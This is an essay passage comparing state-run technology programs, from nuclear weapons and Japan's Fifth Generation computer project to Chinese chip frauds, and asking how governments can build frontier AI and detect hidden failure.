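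### Can a state buy its way around the problem?

An AI laboratory can hire people who have already built frontier models. Weapons programs could rarely hire experienced designers, because governments tried to stop nuclear scientists from helping other states. Of the programs that MacKenzie and Spinardi could document, only Britain's had significant personal contact with an earlier design team. Hiring experienced people can make a large difference. In the 1930s, according to Dennis, people who had only read about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often couldn't build one without a student from the Berkeley laboratory where it was invented. The physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

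Most people who have trained frontier models work for a few companies, and a government would have to outbid those companies to hire them. Each of them also knows only part of the process. The British scientists at Los Alamos had worked in many of its divisions, but back home they found that none of them knew how to make the containers for molten plutonium. A state that hires ten star researchers may find similar gaps in their knowledge, and it still has to get them to work together. It also has to recognize a good researcher, which Juan Perón failed to do when he hired Ronald Richter.

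Published research helps a newcomer as well, and open-weight models help more than any paper. Pakistan received instructions and had to learn how to use them, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a downloaded model within hours. Even seeing a rival succeed is useful. The British test of 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and a new model likewise shows other laboratories which abilities are worth pursuing.

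A model's weights don't include the data, the training code or the failed attempts behind them, so a laboratory can adapt the model without knowing how to train its successor. The leading laboratories have also become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, its training data or the compute used to train it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published some of what the American leaders now withhold, but anyone who relies on these releases needs the companies to keep giving their models away.

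Renting compute lets a laboratory skip the kind of work that took most of the Manhattan Project's money, because the data center's owner handles construction, cooling and power. However, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* notes that developers at the largest scale usually either own their training hardware or rent it through private agreements, not at public list prices. The paper's estimates also add 23 percent to the cost of the chips to cover the networking that connects them. Export controls can shut a government out of this market, and few data centers anywhere are big enough for the largest runs.

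Equipment isn't enough either. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, and its scientists had plenty of computing power. But MacKenzie and Spinardi, relying on inspectors' reports from after the 1991 war, describe a lack of skilled staff as the program's critical weakness.

The most important difference is probably the speed of trial and error. Nuclear tests were expensive and politically sensitive, and each one destroyed the instruments closest to the blast. Designers mainly learned the combined result of everything that happened inside the bomb, so several explanations could fit the same measurement. An AI researcher can train a small model in hours, change one thing and train it again. A few people can then use experiments to settle the kind of question that weapons designers had to leave to their senior colleagues' judgment. This reduces the need for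 a large organization with a well-established hierarchy of experts.

Small trials can mislead, though, as Los Alamos discovered in 1944. Its physicists had studied tiny samples of plutonium made in cyclotrons and had planned a bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another. The plutonium from the reactors contained much more of an isotope that emits stray neutrons, which would have set off the chain reaction too early and spoiled the explosion. The laboratory abandoned that design in July and had to reorganize around a different one. Settings that work in a small AI model can likewise make a large one unstable. A laboratory that can afford only one full-size training run needs people who can tell which small results will hold, and managers who will listen when those people say the run isn't ready.

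### How long can a bad decision stay hidden?

If an enrichment program chooses the wrong design for its machines, its engineers have to make the parts, assemble them, run the machines long enough to collect some material, and measure it before they see a poor result. They can then blame a supplier, a leaking pump or an untrained operator, any of which may really be at fault, and nobody outside the program can check.

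In Iraq, if Jafar's electromagnetic design was as poor a choice as Gaurav Kampani believes, the mistake may have gone uncorrected for about six years, until Hussein Kamel took over.

Suppose a minister orders an AI laboratory to use an unproven design for its next model. By testing a small version against a standard model of the same size, the researchers would probably see within a week or two that the new design learns more slowly. If nobody dares to tell the minister, the full training run goes ahead and takes perhaps three months. The finished model scores badly in the laboratory's own evaluation, and once it is public, outsiders can measure the same weakness in a few days. These durations are illustrative, but the ruler could learn of a bad choice in four or five months even if every official kept quiet.

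Outside testing makes progress harder to fake because the laboratory no longer controls the test. Outsiders can write new questions, put them to both the laboratory's model and a rival's, and publish the results. If the weights are public, outsiders can also look for signs that the model is a renamed copy of someone else's.

The check weakens when laboratories prepare for the test itself. A laboratory can train on a benchmark's questions, try many versions privately and announce the best score, or submit a version that differs from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, and the public version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. Outsiders noticed the discrepancy quickly because they could run the public version.

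The best protection against a laboratory hiding poor progress is a set of test questions it has never seen, written and kept by someone independent of it. An authoritarian government can easily remove that protection by letting a loyal institute run the tests or by reserving the model for its security services. A secret national project in a democracy could lose it too, because secrecy recreates the conditions in which Iraq's scientists could hide their delays. How openly a government runs its project may therefore matter more than whether it is building AI or bombs.

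### Can AI supply the missing expertise?

AI systems can write code, run experiments and read the results, which might let a weakly organized laboratory use software for work it can't get done with staff. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) offers some support, finding that language models can identify patterns in experts' decisions and write them out as steps, which helps transfer the experts' tacit knowledge to novices. If this also works for the skills needed to train AI models, one experienced engineer could teach far more people, and a laboratory would lose less when that engineer left.

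A language model can learn only from decisions that someone has recorded. The best records of how to train a frontier model are probably the logs of the few laboratories that have done it, and those laboratories have little reason to share them. A newcomer could extract lessons from its own experts, but a newcomer that lacks expertise has few experts to learn from.

Scholars also disagree about how much tacit knowledge AI can hold. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarizes both sides. The philosopher Céline Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in one technical sense, which concerns how a system is organized internally. Collins and Thorne replied in 2026 that scientists use what they learn in conversation within small, closed groups of experts to decide which papers to take seriously. Language models can't currently reach that knowledge, because most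 of it never gets written down.

The two arguments are partly about different things, because a model might have the right internal structure and still not know what specialists tell each other informally. Collins and Thorne's point is more relevant to a state-run laboratory, since a country far from the leading groups also misses those conversations. But neither argument rests on a study of AI laboratories, where automated experiments might settle questions that other scientists have to settle by reputation.

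I suspect AI assistance makes any given level of capability easier to reach but helps the leading laboratories more. They can use their strongest systems before anyone else can, and they have more compute to run the experiments those systems propose. As code becomes easier to produce, a laboratory's success depends more on which experiments get the compute, and a minister can easily take over that decision.

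AI might help most with the weakness that Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraq and Libya, where rulers couldn't audit their scientists. A ruler's staff could use a language model to check thousands of pages of code and training logs for signs that a project was behind schedule. But the laboratory would supply the logs, and frightened managers could alter them, so the ruler would still need officials who had access to the original records and weren't afraid to report what they found.

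## Why did Japan's Fifth Generation project miss its goals?

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. By the time it ended in 1993, the project had cost about 54 billion yen and produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted. Japan was a democracy with a capable bureaucracy, the kind of state in which Hymans expects technical projects to go well, and no ruler had jailed the project's engineers or dictated their designs. If the project failed, then state-led AI projects can fail even without a ruler's interference.

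### What MITI set out to build

By the late 1970s Japanese computer makers had largely caught up with their foreign competitors, and critics abroad accused them of copying. MITI wanted a project built on original ideas. A committee met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 to decide what to build, according to an account by project researcher Koichi Furukawa reprinted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). It chose a machine that would reason from stored knowledge instead of mainly calculating. The prototype would have a thousand processors and perform 100 million to one billion logical inferences (steps of reasoning) per second.

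In 1982 MITI and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, and Kazuhiro Fuchi headed the project. The plan gave ICOT three years to develop basic technologies, four to build parts of the system and three to build the full prototype. MITI later added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements.

MITI paid the whole research budget but had to negotiate it each year with the Ministry of Finance. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey 2018) gives the funding as $500 million, citing a 1981 planning report. The actual cost was about 8 billion yen for the first stage, 22 billion for the second and just under 25 billion for the third. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) converts the total to $417 million, or less than $40 million a year.

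Ishikawa counts around 100 young engineers at ICOT. Most of the staff were on three-year loans from the computer companies. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri and colleagues (1997) consider these loans an effective way to deal with a Japanese labor market where researchers seldom changed employers.

### Programs made of facts and rules

A logic program is a list of facts and rules, whereas most programs are lists of instructions. The computer works out how to use the facts and rules to answer a question. Suppose a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent. It also contains the rule that X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y and Y is the parent of Z. To name Chie's grandparent, the computer works backward from the rule. It looks for Chie's parent and finds Ben, then looks for Ben's parent and finds Aiko. Prolog,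 the best-known logic programming language, works this way, and if one line of search fails, it goes back and tries another.

Fuchi believed that logic could connect programs that use human knowledge with machines that have many processors. Computer scientists usually treated the two separately. Logic programs seemed well suited to machines with many processors because they often contain questions that the computer can pursue at the same time. One processor could search Chie's mother's side of the family while another searched her father's. Kowalski's *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* gives this potential for parallel computing as one of the reasons for choosing logic.

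Prolog turned out to have no way to coordinate processors that depended on one another's results. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro developed Concurrent Prolog to address this problem while visiting ICOT. ICOT's researchers studied his language and others like it, and one of the researchers, Kazunori Ueda, then designed a simpler language called GHC.

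In GHC, each rule begins with a test called a guard. The computer commits to the first rule whose guard succeeds and discards the others. A program looking for Chie's grandparents might therefore choose her mother's side and never search her father's. In exchange, one part of a program can wait for a value that another part is computing, so the machine can divide the work among many processors. ICOT made GHC the core of a language called KL1, then wrote its operating system in KL1 and built its parallel machines to run the language.

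Warren, a logic programming researcher at the University of Bristol, objected in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that the change required programmers to spell out how to do the work in parallel. The original attraction had been that they could describe a problem and leave the method to the computer. He thought KL1 was too primitive for most users but not primitive enough to make the hardware run efficiently.

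### How ordinary computers caught up

ICOT did meet its main numerical target. Its parallel inference machines ran more than 100 million inferences per second, about 2,500 times as many as the best Prolog systems, which managed about 40,000 when the project began. Warren notes that a KL1 inference does slightly less than a Prolog one, but he called the speed "quite remarkable" and compared building a whole machine and operating system around a language like KL1 to climbing Everest. The machines did not reach the upper target of one billion, though Furukawa expected that one filling a large cabinet might do so around 2000.

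ICOT's parallel machines and its earlier workstations used processors that its researchers and industrial partners had designed specifically to run logic programs. A specialized processor can be faster than an ordinary one of the same age, but companies that sell ordinary processors in large numbers keep releasing faster ones. By Furukawa's figures, the speed of ICOT's individual processors quadrupled every three years. If commercial processors improved as quickly, new ones would match a specialized machine that was originally four times faster in three years, about the length of one of ICOT's stages.

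Warren wrote in 1992 that advanced commercial processors already matched or beat ICOT's workstations at running Prolog. He also thought that commercial parallel computers might come close to ICOT's best machines if someone adapted ICOT's software to run on them. That was difficult because ICOT had written the software for its own hardware. Researchers elsewhere who wanted to try the most advanced programs needed a machine that hardly anyone outside Japan owned.

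Software designed for other kinds of programs also did better. According to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), compilers (which translate programs into instructions the hardware can carry out) that used technology from an older language, Simula, far outperformed ICOT's. The paper isn't neutral, because it favors a competing approach in which parts of a program send one another messages, but Warren's complaints about KL1 are consistent with its claim.

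The bet on AI also went badly, though more slowly. In the 1980s many companies tried expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Logic programming offered a tidy way to write such rules, but someone still had to work out what the rules were. In Kahaner's report, a manager at the agency that helped plan the project says that trying expert systems had become popular, but that they would not spread further until there were better ways to develop them. Much later, neural networks that learn from large amounts of data displaced hand-written rules.

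ICOT's researchers were right that AI would need many processors working at once. But neural networks mostly use those processors for repetitive arithmetic, the kind of parallel work that ICOT wanted its machines to go beyond.

### Who set the goals?

In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign researchers to a workshop to evaluate the project. Many of them were friends of the project, and the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* thanks its guests for ten years of cooperation and encouragement. Shapiro (1992), who was one of the speakers, half-jokingly described the event as "psychological warfare" waged by the "Logic Programming Mafia" to persuade two MITI officials to keep ICOT open.

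Warren thought the project was a considerable success. Bibel, who had shared Fuchi's vision since they met in 1979, called it outstanding in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). He judged that ICOT had met all its core milestones, though he thought checking off targets from 1981 was a poor way to assess basic research.

Praise from such judges is weak evidence, but their criticisms deserve more attention. Shapiro admitted that people who believed in the project had expected it to prove logic programming superior beyond doubt and to have commercial applications well under way by 1992. Neither had happened. ICOT had written programs for designing chips, analyzing genetic data and proving theorems, but Shapiro said it had developed them in an artificial setting, and he thought the people who needed an application should develop it. Warren wanted ICOT to compare its programs with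 the best conventional ones.

Stevens gives the clearest verdict in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. He concluded that a whole computing system could be built on logic programming, but that people would not immediately switch to it and that the special hardware did not run knowledge-based programs faster than ordinary computers. He was emphatic that Japan had gained a new standing in computer science.

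Defenders say critics measured the project against goals it never had. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI wanted to fund basic research to benefit researchers everywhere, not to make Japanese companies more competitive, and that it succeeded. Garvey also stresses that the project was open to foreigners and planned no commercial products.

Furukawa supports them, writing that Japan was turning from catching up toward contributing to world science. But he wrote this in 1993, when it was already clear that companies had not adopted ICOT's machines. Shapiro's 1982 report, which he quoted at the workshop ten years later, is better evidence because it was written before the outcome was known. It listed two goals: original research that Japan would share with the world, and integrated systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade."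 ICOT achieved the first goal. It also built the integrated systems, but the applications of the 1990s ran on other computers.

Outsiders exaggerated the project's aims. Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of expert systems, praised the project in a 1981 speech in Tokyo, then traveled around the United States at his own expense to warn computer scientists about it. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck claimed that Japan meant to become the world's dominant industrial power through computing. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum used the Japanese threat to revive American funding for AI, which had fallen in the 1970s after researchers failed to keep their promises.

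Still, the goals Feigenbaum exaggerated were already ambitious. Warren, who admired the project, called its original plan "broad and fuzzy" and some of its objectives apparently grandiose. Fuchi didn't blame only foreigners. In a 1992 New York Times story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, he said the project faced criticism "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals."

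### The rival programs

Feigenbaum's warning spurred new research programs in the United States and Europe. Thirteen American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) for joint research. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar program whose aims included self-driving tanks. Britain launched the $500 million Alvey program, and the European ESPRIT program received $1.5 billion over five years.

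Alvey ended in 1990 and Strategic Computing in 1993, and neither produced the intelligent machines that had justified the alarm. By then the boom in AI had collapsed. Garvey complains that Americans called the Japanese project a failure without judging their own programs by the same standard.

Governments and companies in several countries had spent heavily on AI under different managers and with different technical plans, and none of them achieved a lasting breakthrough. Warren thought ICOT's research was as good as that of MCC and of two comparable institutes in Europe. So part of the explanation must be that 1980s computers and methods were inadequate for the task, however well anyone organized the work. That explains why ICOT didn't build intelligent machines, but not why it kept designing special hardware while ordinary computers caught up.

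### Free to stay on the wrong path

ICOT had much of the professional autonomy that Hymans thinks makes projects succeed sooner. Its researchers replaced the project's main language after it had started, which cautious officials would probably not have allowed. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) compares the research environment there favorably with those at IBM and SRI, an American research institute. None of the foreign evaluators reported that politicians chose the methods.

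ICOT was not fully autonomous, however. As Warren understood it, ICOT could not choose most of its staff, and people left just as they became experienced. He also thought the research needed room to change direction, but MITI had set it up as an industrial development project, with dates and hardware milestones fixed in advance.

*R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT's own account, says instead that ICOT planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, so that it could use what it had learned. Both descriptions can be right. ICOT could revise its plans for the next machine, but in each revision it still assumed that the machine would run logic programs on special hardware. The planning committee had chosen a logic language as the link between hardware and software before ICOT opened, and Fuchi had talked about this vision in 1979.

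Committing early to one approach was reasonable in itself. The *Report on FGCS Project* calls ICOT's consistent pursuit of logic programming "a very wise behavior," and its author had done the same at a research center in Europe. An institute that changed course whenever a rival looked promising would never find out whether its own idea worked. But a director who commits to one approach also needs to know what result would persuade him to give it up.

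In 1944, Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium would not work in the bomb it had planned. ICOT's main measure, inferences per second, could not reveal a comparable problem, because it rose impressively whether or not users would be better off with an ordinary computer. A minister who left ICOT alone and checked its milestones would have seen a project on schedule, even though nobody had falsified the results.

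MITI paid for the research, and the companies that supplied engineers did not have to sell what those engineers made. If they had, customers might have noticed the project's problems sooner. Stevens concluded that government-backed consortia may not be able to "read the market," especially over a long period.

Some of MITI's other projects support this view. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano 1989) describes a project begun in 1976 in which 17 companies spent 7.5 billion yen on tools for writing software. They chose PL/I, a language that never caught on. They also designed the tools for programmers who wrote a whole program and ran it later, just as programmers were moving to terminals that let them correct a program as they worked. The teams kept to their early plans anyway, and the project produced little that others could use.

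An earlier MITI project, on reading images and Japanese characters, did better. The work tended to merge with what the companies were already doing, and Toshiba and Fujitsu turned some of it into products, including post office machines that read addresses. The same ministry oversaw both projects, so political control is unlikely to explain why their results differed. But image reading may have been an easier problem, and two projects are too few to show how much the companies' interest in the results mattered.

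More commercial pressure would not necessarily have produced better AI. Customers in 1985 would probably have asked ICOT for expert systems and had little reason to pay for neural networks, which took decades to become useful. But ICOT did lack a serious attempt to prove its approach wrong. A second team working on the same problems from the start with ordinary commercial computers could have made that attempt for a small part of the project's 54 billion yen.

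## Why did some Chinese state-backed chip projects end in fraud?

ICOT's machines ran as fast as its researchers reported, but hardly anyone outside Japan wanted them. Some of China's attempts to make its own computer chips ended in fraud. In 2003 a Shanghai professor unveiled a Chinese processor that turned out to be American, and in 2020 a planned $20 billion chip factory in Wuhan ran out of money before it had made a single chip. Both projects received public money. But the government also backed SMIC, which now makes China's most advanced chips, so subsidy alone can't explain the fraud.

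### The chip from Motorola

Chen Jin studied computer engineering at the University of Texas while working at Motorola's research center in Austin, then returned to Shanghai. In 2003 he announced the Hanxin, or "China chip," a digital signal processor, which handles sound, images and radio signals. China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006) reports that his rewards included a huge research grant from Beijing and a deanship at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Months later the Ministry of Science and Technology announced two more of his chips. The government had said its own appraisers tested them, according to Semiconductor Digest (2006).

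Those appraisers were poorly placed to doubt Chen. *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (China Daily, 2006) reports that the official investigation found he had deceived appraisal teams from the central government, the city, his university and the ministries that funded his work. These bodies had paid, employed or celebrated him, so a bad result would have embarrassed them too. The appraisers may also have tested only whether the chip worked, which wouldn't reveal who designed it, because a Motorola processor with a new label still works.

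People close to the work exposed Chen. In December 2005 a former colleague, and by some accounts a group of lab assistants, wrote to the government that the chips were fake. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* reports that an assistant, apparently afraid of being implicated, posted the accusation on a Xinhua bulletin board on January 17, 2006. That month the science ministry began investigating four generations of the chip, according to The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006). On May 12 the university fired Chen, and two government bodies cut off his funding.

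It is less clear how much of the Hanxin series was fake. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the university identified the chip as Motorola's DSP 56800E, and that the object displayed at the 2003 launch was a painted piece of metal. But according to China Daily (2006), the university also said, much more mildly, that none of the Hanxin chips were world-leading. Some of the later chips may have been real but weak.

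Chen reported progress he had not made, much as Iraqi scientists promised Saddam a breakthrough they could not deliver, but he seems to have done it for rewards and not out of fear. A government can therefore get false progress reports without threatening anyone, if it pays well for results that it cannot, or does not, check.

### A factory that never made a chip

In January 2021, the Chinese business news site 36Kr published an investigation of Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC). The article later disappeared, but *Billion Dollar Heist* (Boyd, 2021) translates it, and *Out of bargaining chips* (Gan) gives a shorter English version. Since both come from the same investigation, they count as a single source. The South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors* (2021) confirms much of the story from its own interviews, site visits and documents.

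HSMC's founder called himself Cao Shan and had business cards that gave his title as vice president of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's leading contract chipmaker. According to 36Kr, his real name was Bao Enbao, he had taken the other name from his family's driver, and he had finished only primary school. He failed to win backing in Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing. In November 2017, the government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, set up HSMC with him.

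Bao's company promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90 percent of HSMC but never paid. The district paid 200 million yuan for the remaining 10 percent, then invested about 8 billion more in early 2019. City planning records show total investment of 15.3 billion yuan, about $2.4 billion, by the end of that year.

HSMC had no chip for anyone to certify, so it relied on other people's reputations. It offered a recruiting firm a million yuan to bring in Chiang Shang-yi, who had once run research at TSMC. He became chief executive in 2019, and engineers followed him. ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, inspected the team, reportedly called the team the best it had seen in mainland China, and sold HSMC a machine. HSMC held a ceremony when the machine arrived in December 2019. A month later it mortgaged the machine, still unused, for 580 million yuan, and Gan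 reports that nobody told Chiang.

The engineers found that the factory was badly built. Bao had bought old drawings of another company's plant (TSMC's according to Boyd, SMIC's according to Gan) and hired a contractor that had never built a chip factory. Workers had to raise the ceiling to bring in the lithography machine.

The people HSMC owed money were the first to raise the alarm in public. In 2019 a contractor complained about unpaid bills, and a Wuhan court froze the land for the second phase of the factory. In January 2020 construction workers stormed the district government's offices to demand their wages. Chiang resigned in June, and in July the district admitted that the project was badly short of capital. According to Gan, the district took over HSMC in November, but the South China Morning Post reported that the city did so in December. By March 2021 most of the staff had gone.

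It is still unclear where the money went. 36Kr estimated that HSMC should have had 12.4 billion yuan left in July 2020, when it had little more than 10 million. That estimate assumes the figures in the planning records were for cash HSMC had received. If they included work under way or money only pledged, much less is missing. 36Kr also traced payments to a training company run by the brother of HSMC's chairwoman. The company hired engineers to write presentations about their previous employers' technology and sold the presentations to HSMC. Neither Boyd nor Gan mentions criminal charges against the founders, so the case for fraud is based on journalism rather than a court's findings.

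### Stolen money and honest failure

A chip project can lose money to thieves even when its technology is real. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company partly owned by Tsinghua University's holding company, grew from assets of 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, largely by buying other firms. In May 2025 a court in Jilin Province gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a death sentence with a two-year reprieve. According to *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (Cui, 2025), Zhao let an associate's company cheaply buy property that Unigroup should have bought, which cost the state more than 470 million yuan. He also steered profitable business to associates and overpaid their companies for construction services, which cost another 890 million. A smaller scheme harmed a listed company that he controlled.

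None of this involved a fake chip. According to Qin (2025), in *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*, some of the contracts were for a campus serving Yangtze Memory, which makes real memory chips. The thefts were also too small to explain Unigroup's collapse. The losses in the verdict total about 1.4 billion yuan, less than half a percent of the company's assets in 2019. Qin traces its default in November 2020 to short-term borrowing for investments that took years to pay off. Once Tsinghua University began to withdraw its support, Unigroup could no longer sell new bonds.

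The national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has its own corruption scandal. The central government created the fund in 2014 and raised 138.7 billion yuan in the first round and 204.1 billion in the second. In July 2022, Caixin's *Head of China's Biggest Chip Investment Fund Under Probe* (2022) reported that the fund's president, Ding Wenwu, was under investigation. The South China Morning Post's *China's state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal* reported that at least three senior executives came under investigation. According to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), Ding and another former executive, Lu Jun, were still awaiting trial in early 2026. The authorities have released few details, so outsiders can't tell whether bribery changed which companies got the money.

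Other projects may have failed without fraud. GlobalFoundries, an established American chipmaker, and the city of Chengdu set up a plant that sat idle for almost two years before closing in 2020. A $3 billion project in Nanjing went bankrupt the same year after failing to attract investors. The South China Morning Post calls such projects poorly planned and doesn't accuse them of fraud. But it is often hard for outsiders to tell fraud from failure. Boyd's translation notes that when a chip project collapses, the cause could be dishonest investors, interfering officials or the technology itself, and local governments prefer not to say which.

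### Why officials paid

China's central government sets broad goals, and local governments compete to carry them out. Kevin Xu, a writer whom Boyd quotes, says local officials want results that will help them get promoted. A chip factory takes years to produce anything useful, but an official can announce the investment at once. When HSMC was announced, local authorities promised 50,000 jobs and 60 billion yuan in annual output.

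Dongxihu was also trying to catch up with another part of Wuhan, where Yangtze Memory had already succeeded in making flash memory, the chips that store data in phones. Across China, semiconductor projects were set up in 15 provinces and at least 29 cities in the first half of 2020 alone, and companies that made cement or clothing announced that they were entering the chip business.

Bao seems to have understood what officials wanted. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes that fit more transistors into the same space. When an employee asked why HSMC didn't start with something easier, he answered that a 65nm factory would make the company worth 8 billion yuan and a 14nm one would make it worth 120 billion. An experienced funder would have seen this ambition as a warning, because new chipmakers normally start with older processes and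 move to newer ones.

Still, the district didn't need much expertise to expose Bao. A call to TSMC would have shown that it had no vice president named Cao Shan. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes a ruler in Iraq who wanted the truth but lacked the institutions to get it, whereas officials in Dongxihu may have preferred not to look. Better technical advisers would help such a ruler, but they would do little when officials don't want to know. In that case, the project has to be checked by someone who gains nothing from it.

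Another drawback of competition between local governments was that Bao needed only one of them to say yes. Officials in four other cities turned him away, but that protected only their own budgets. Central funding was somewhat harder to get, since HSMC's factory was too incomplete to qualify.

By October 2020 more than ten prominent projects had reportedly failed, and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said it would hold responsible anyone who had supported a failed project. This should make officials more careful about new projects, but it could also give them another reason to hide failing ones. An investor told 36Kr that when local governments discover fraud, they already tend to absorb the loss and stop talking about it.

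### What the same policy built

SMIC shows that the policy could also work. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes SMIC as the only Chinese company that mass-produces logic chips, which do the computing, at the 7nm level. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity, up from 68.1 percent in early 2023, and could not keep up with demand.

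Huawei, which designs chips that SMIC makes, lost access to many American technologies when the United States blacklisted it in 2019. TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough* describes how a secret backup project, led by the head of Huawei's chip business, kept the company going until 2023, when it released a phone with a 7nm chip from SMIC. Huawei says it has since shipped more than 100 million devices with its Kirin chips, a figure that Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) repeats.

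Huawei's claims about future chips deserve the same caution as Chen's press conferences, and in May 2026 it offered no independent data for them. But outsiders can check the chips it already sells by buying a Huawei phone and taking it apart. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes one such teardown. SMIC had packed transistors more densely, but the chip was still much less efficient than foreign competitors' chips. TSMC, by comparison, already manufactures at 2nm.

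The memory makers have also produced real chips. Yangtze Memory, which took money from the Big Fund's first round, was making flash memory with 64 layers of storage cells by the time HSMC was failing. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM, computers' working memory, in September 2026. Ma writes for a state-run newspaper, and a company's announcement doesn't show how its chips compare in price or quality with those of the few foreign firms that dominate the market.

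The main dispute about the advanced chips concerns yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. If half of them fail, each working chip costs about twice as much to make and the factory supplies half as many. A teardown of the phone can't show the yield, because the phone contains only a chip that worked. SMIC's accounts don't show it either. Its gross margin of 25.3 percent covers all its products, including many that are older and easier to make. A manufacturer whose customers can't go elsewhere can also pass on some of the cost of failed chips.

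There is some statistical evidence that the Big Fund helped. In *National Industrial Investment Fund and Enterprise Value*, Luo, Song and Xie compared companies the fund had invested in, before and after the investment, with companies it had not yet backed. The investment raised the companies' value by making it easier for them to raise money and improving the market's confidence. But investors may value state support for its own sake, so a higher valuation is weak evidence of better chips. HSMC's state backing also helped persuade Chiang that it was a serious company.

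### Engineers, patience and customers

Some projects failed despite having experienced engineers. HSMC had more than 400 employees at its peak, many of them well qualified, and GlobalFoundries knew how to run a chip factory before it went to Chengdu. But HSMC's engineers had no control over the project's money. In Hymans's terms, they had little professional autonomy, although private managers rather than a ruler denied it to them.

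Patient funding helped the honest companies. SMIC's profit fell by more than 60 percent in 2023, when it had too much capacity and had to cut prices. The Big Fund's first round has been running for over a decade. Song Chunyu, a Lenovo executive quoted in Boyd's translation, thinks building a chip industry takes 20 to 30 years. But patient funders are also easier to cheat. HSMC kept going for more than a year after a court froze part of its land.

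Some investors see the frauds as an acceptable consequence of moving fast. They point out that China's solar and electric car industries also went through a period of subsidies, waste and scandal before becoming world leaders. HSMC's engineers found new jobs quickly, so their skills were not lost. But these investors have money in the chip industry, and both of their examples are industries that survived. They also leave out the unpaid builders who stormed a government office to ask for their wages.

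The most important difference between these frauds and SMIC is probably that SMIC had customers. The appraisers who approved the Hanxin didn't have to build anything with it, and HSMC collapsed before it had anything to sell. Huawei had to put SMIC's chips into phones and sell them, and if the chips had failed, no official could have hidden it for long. The comparison is imperfect because a company usually gets customers only once its product works. But customers also check the product again with every order, which an appraisal team doesn't.

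This check is weaker when customers have no choice. American export controls have cut Chinese firms off from the best foreign factories, and about 90 percent of SMIC's revenue now comes from China. Beijing is also telling chipmakers how much of their silicon to buy at home and pushing AI laboratories toward Chinese processors. These buyers will still notice a chip that doesn't work, but they may have to accept one that is slow, expensive or late.

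## Did China's crackdown on technology firms set back its AI?

Beijing wanted Huawei and SMIC to succeed, but from late 2020 to mid-2023 it targeted some of the country's most successful private technology companies with fines, investigations and, for tutoring firms, a ban on their main business. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent made their money from shopping, games and payments, but they also employed many AI researchers and invested in young firms. The campaign seems to have hurt consumer internet start-ups considerably. The harm to AI is harder to establish and was probably smaller.

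### From the Ant share sale to the easing

On November 3, 2020, regulators halted Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. Ant, a payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, had expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a world record. Ten days earlier its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized China's financial regulators in a speech.

Antitrust officials raided Alibaba that December. On February 7, 2021, the government issued antitrust guidelines for internet platforms, and in April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.79 billion) under the Anti-Monopoly Law for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021) puts the fine at 4 percent of the company's 2019 sales in China. According to Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking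 Antitrust Fine*, the regulator attached a guidance letter, the first of its kind, and Alibaba had to confirm its compliance for three years. In October the regulator fined Meituan, a food delivery company, 3.443 billion yuan for abusing its market position.

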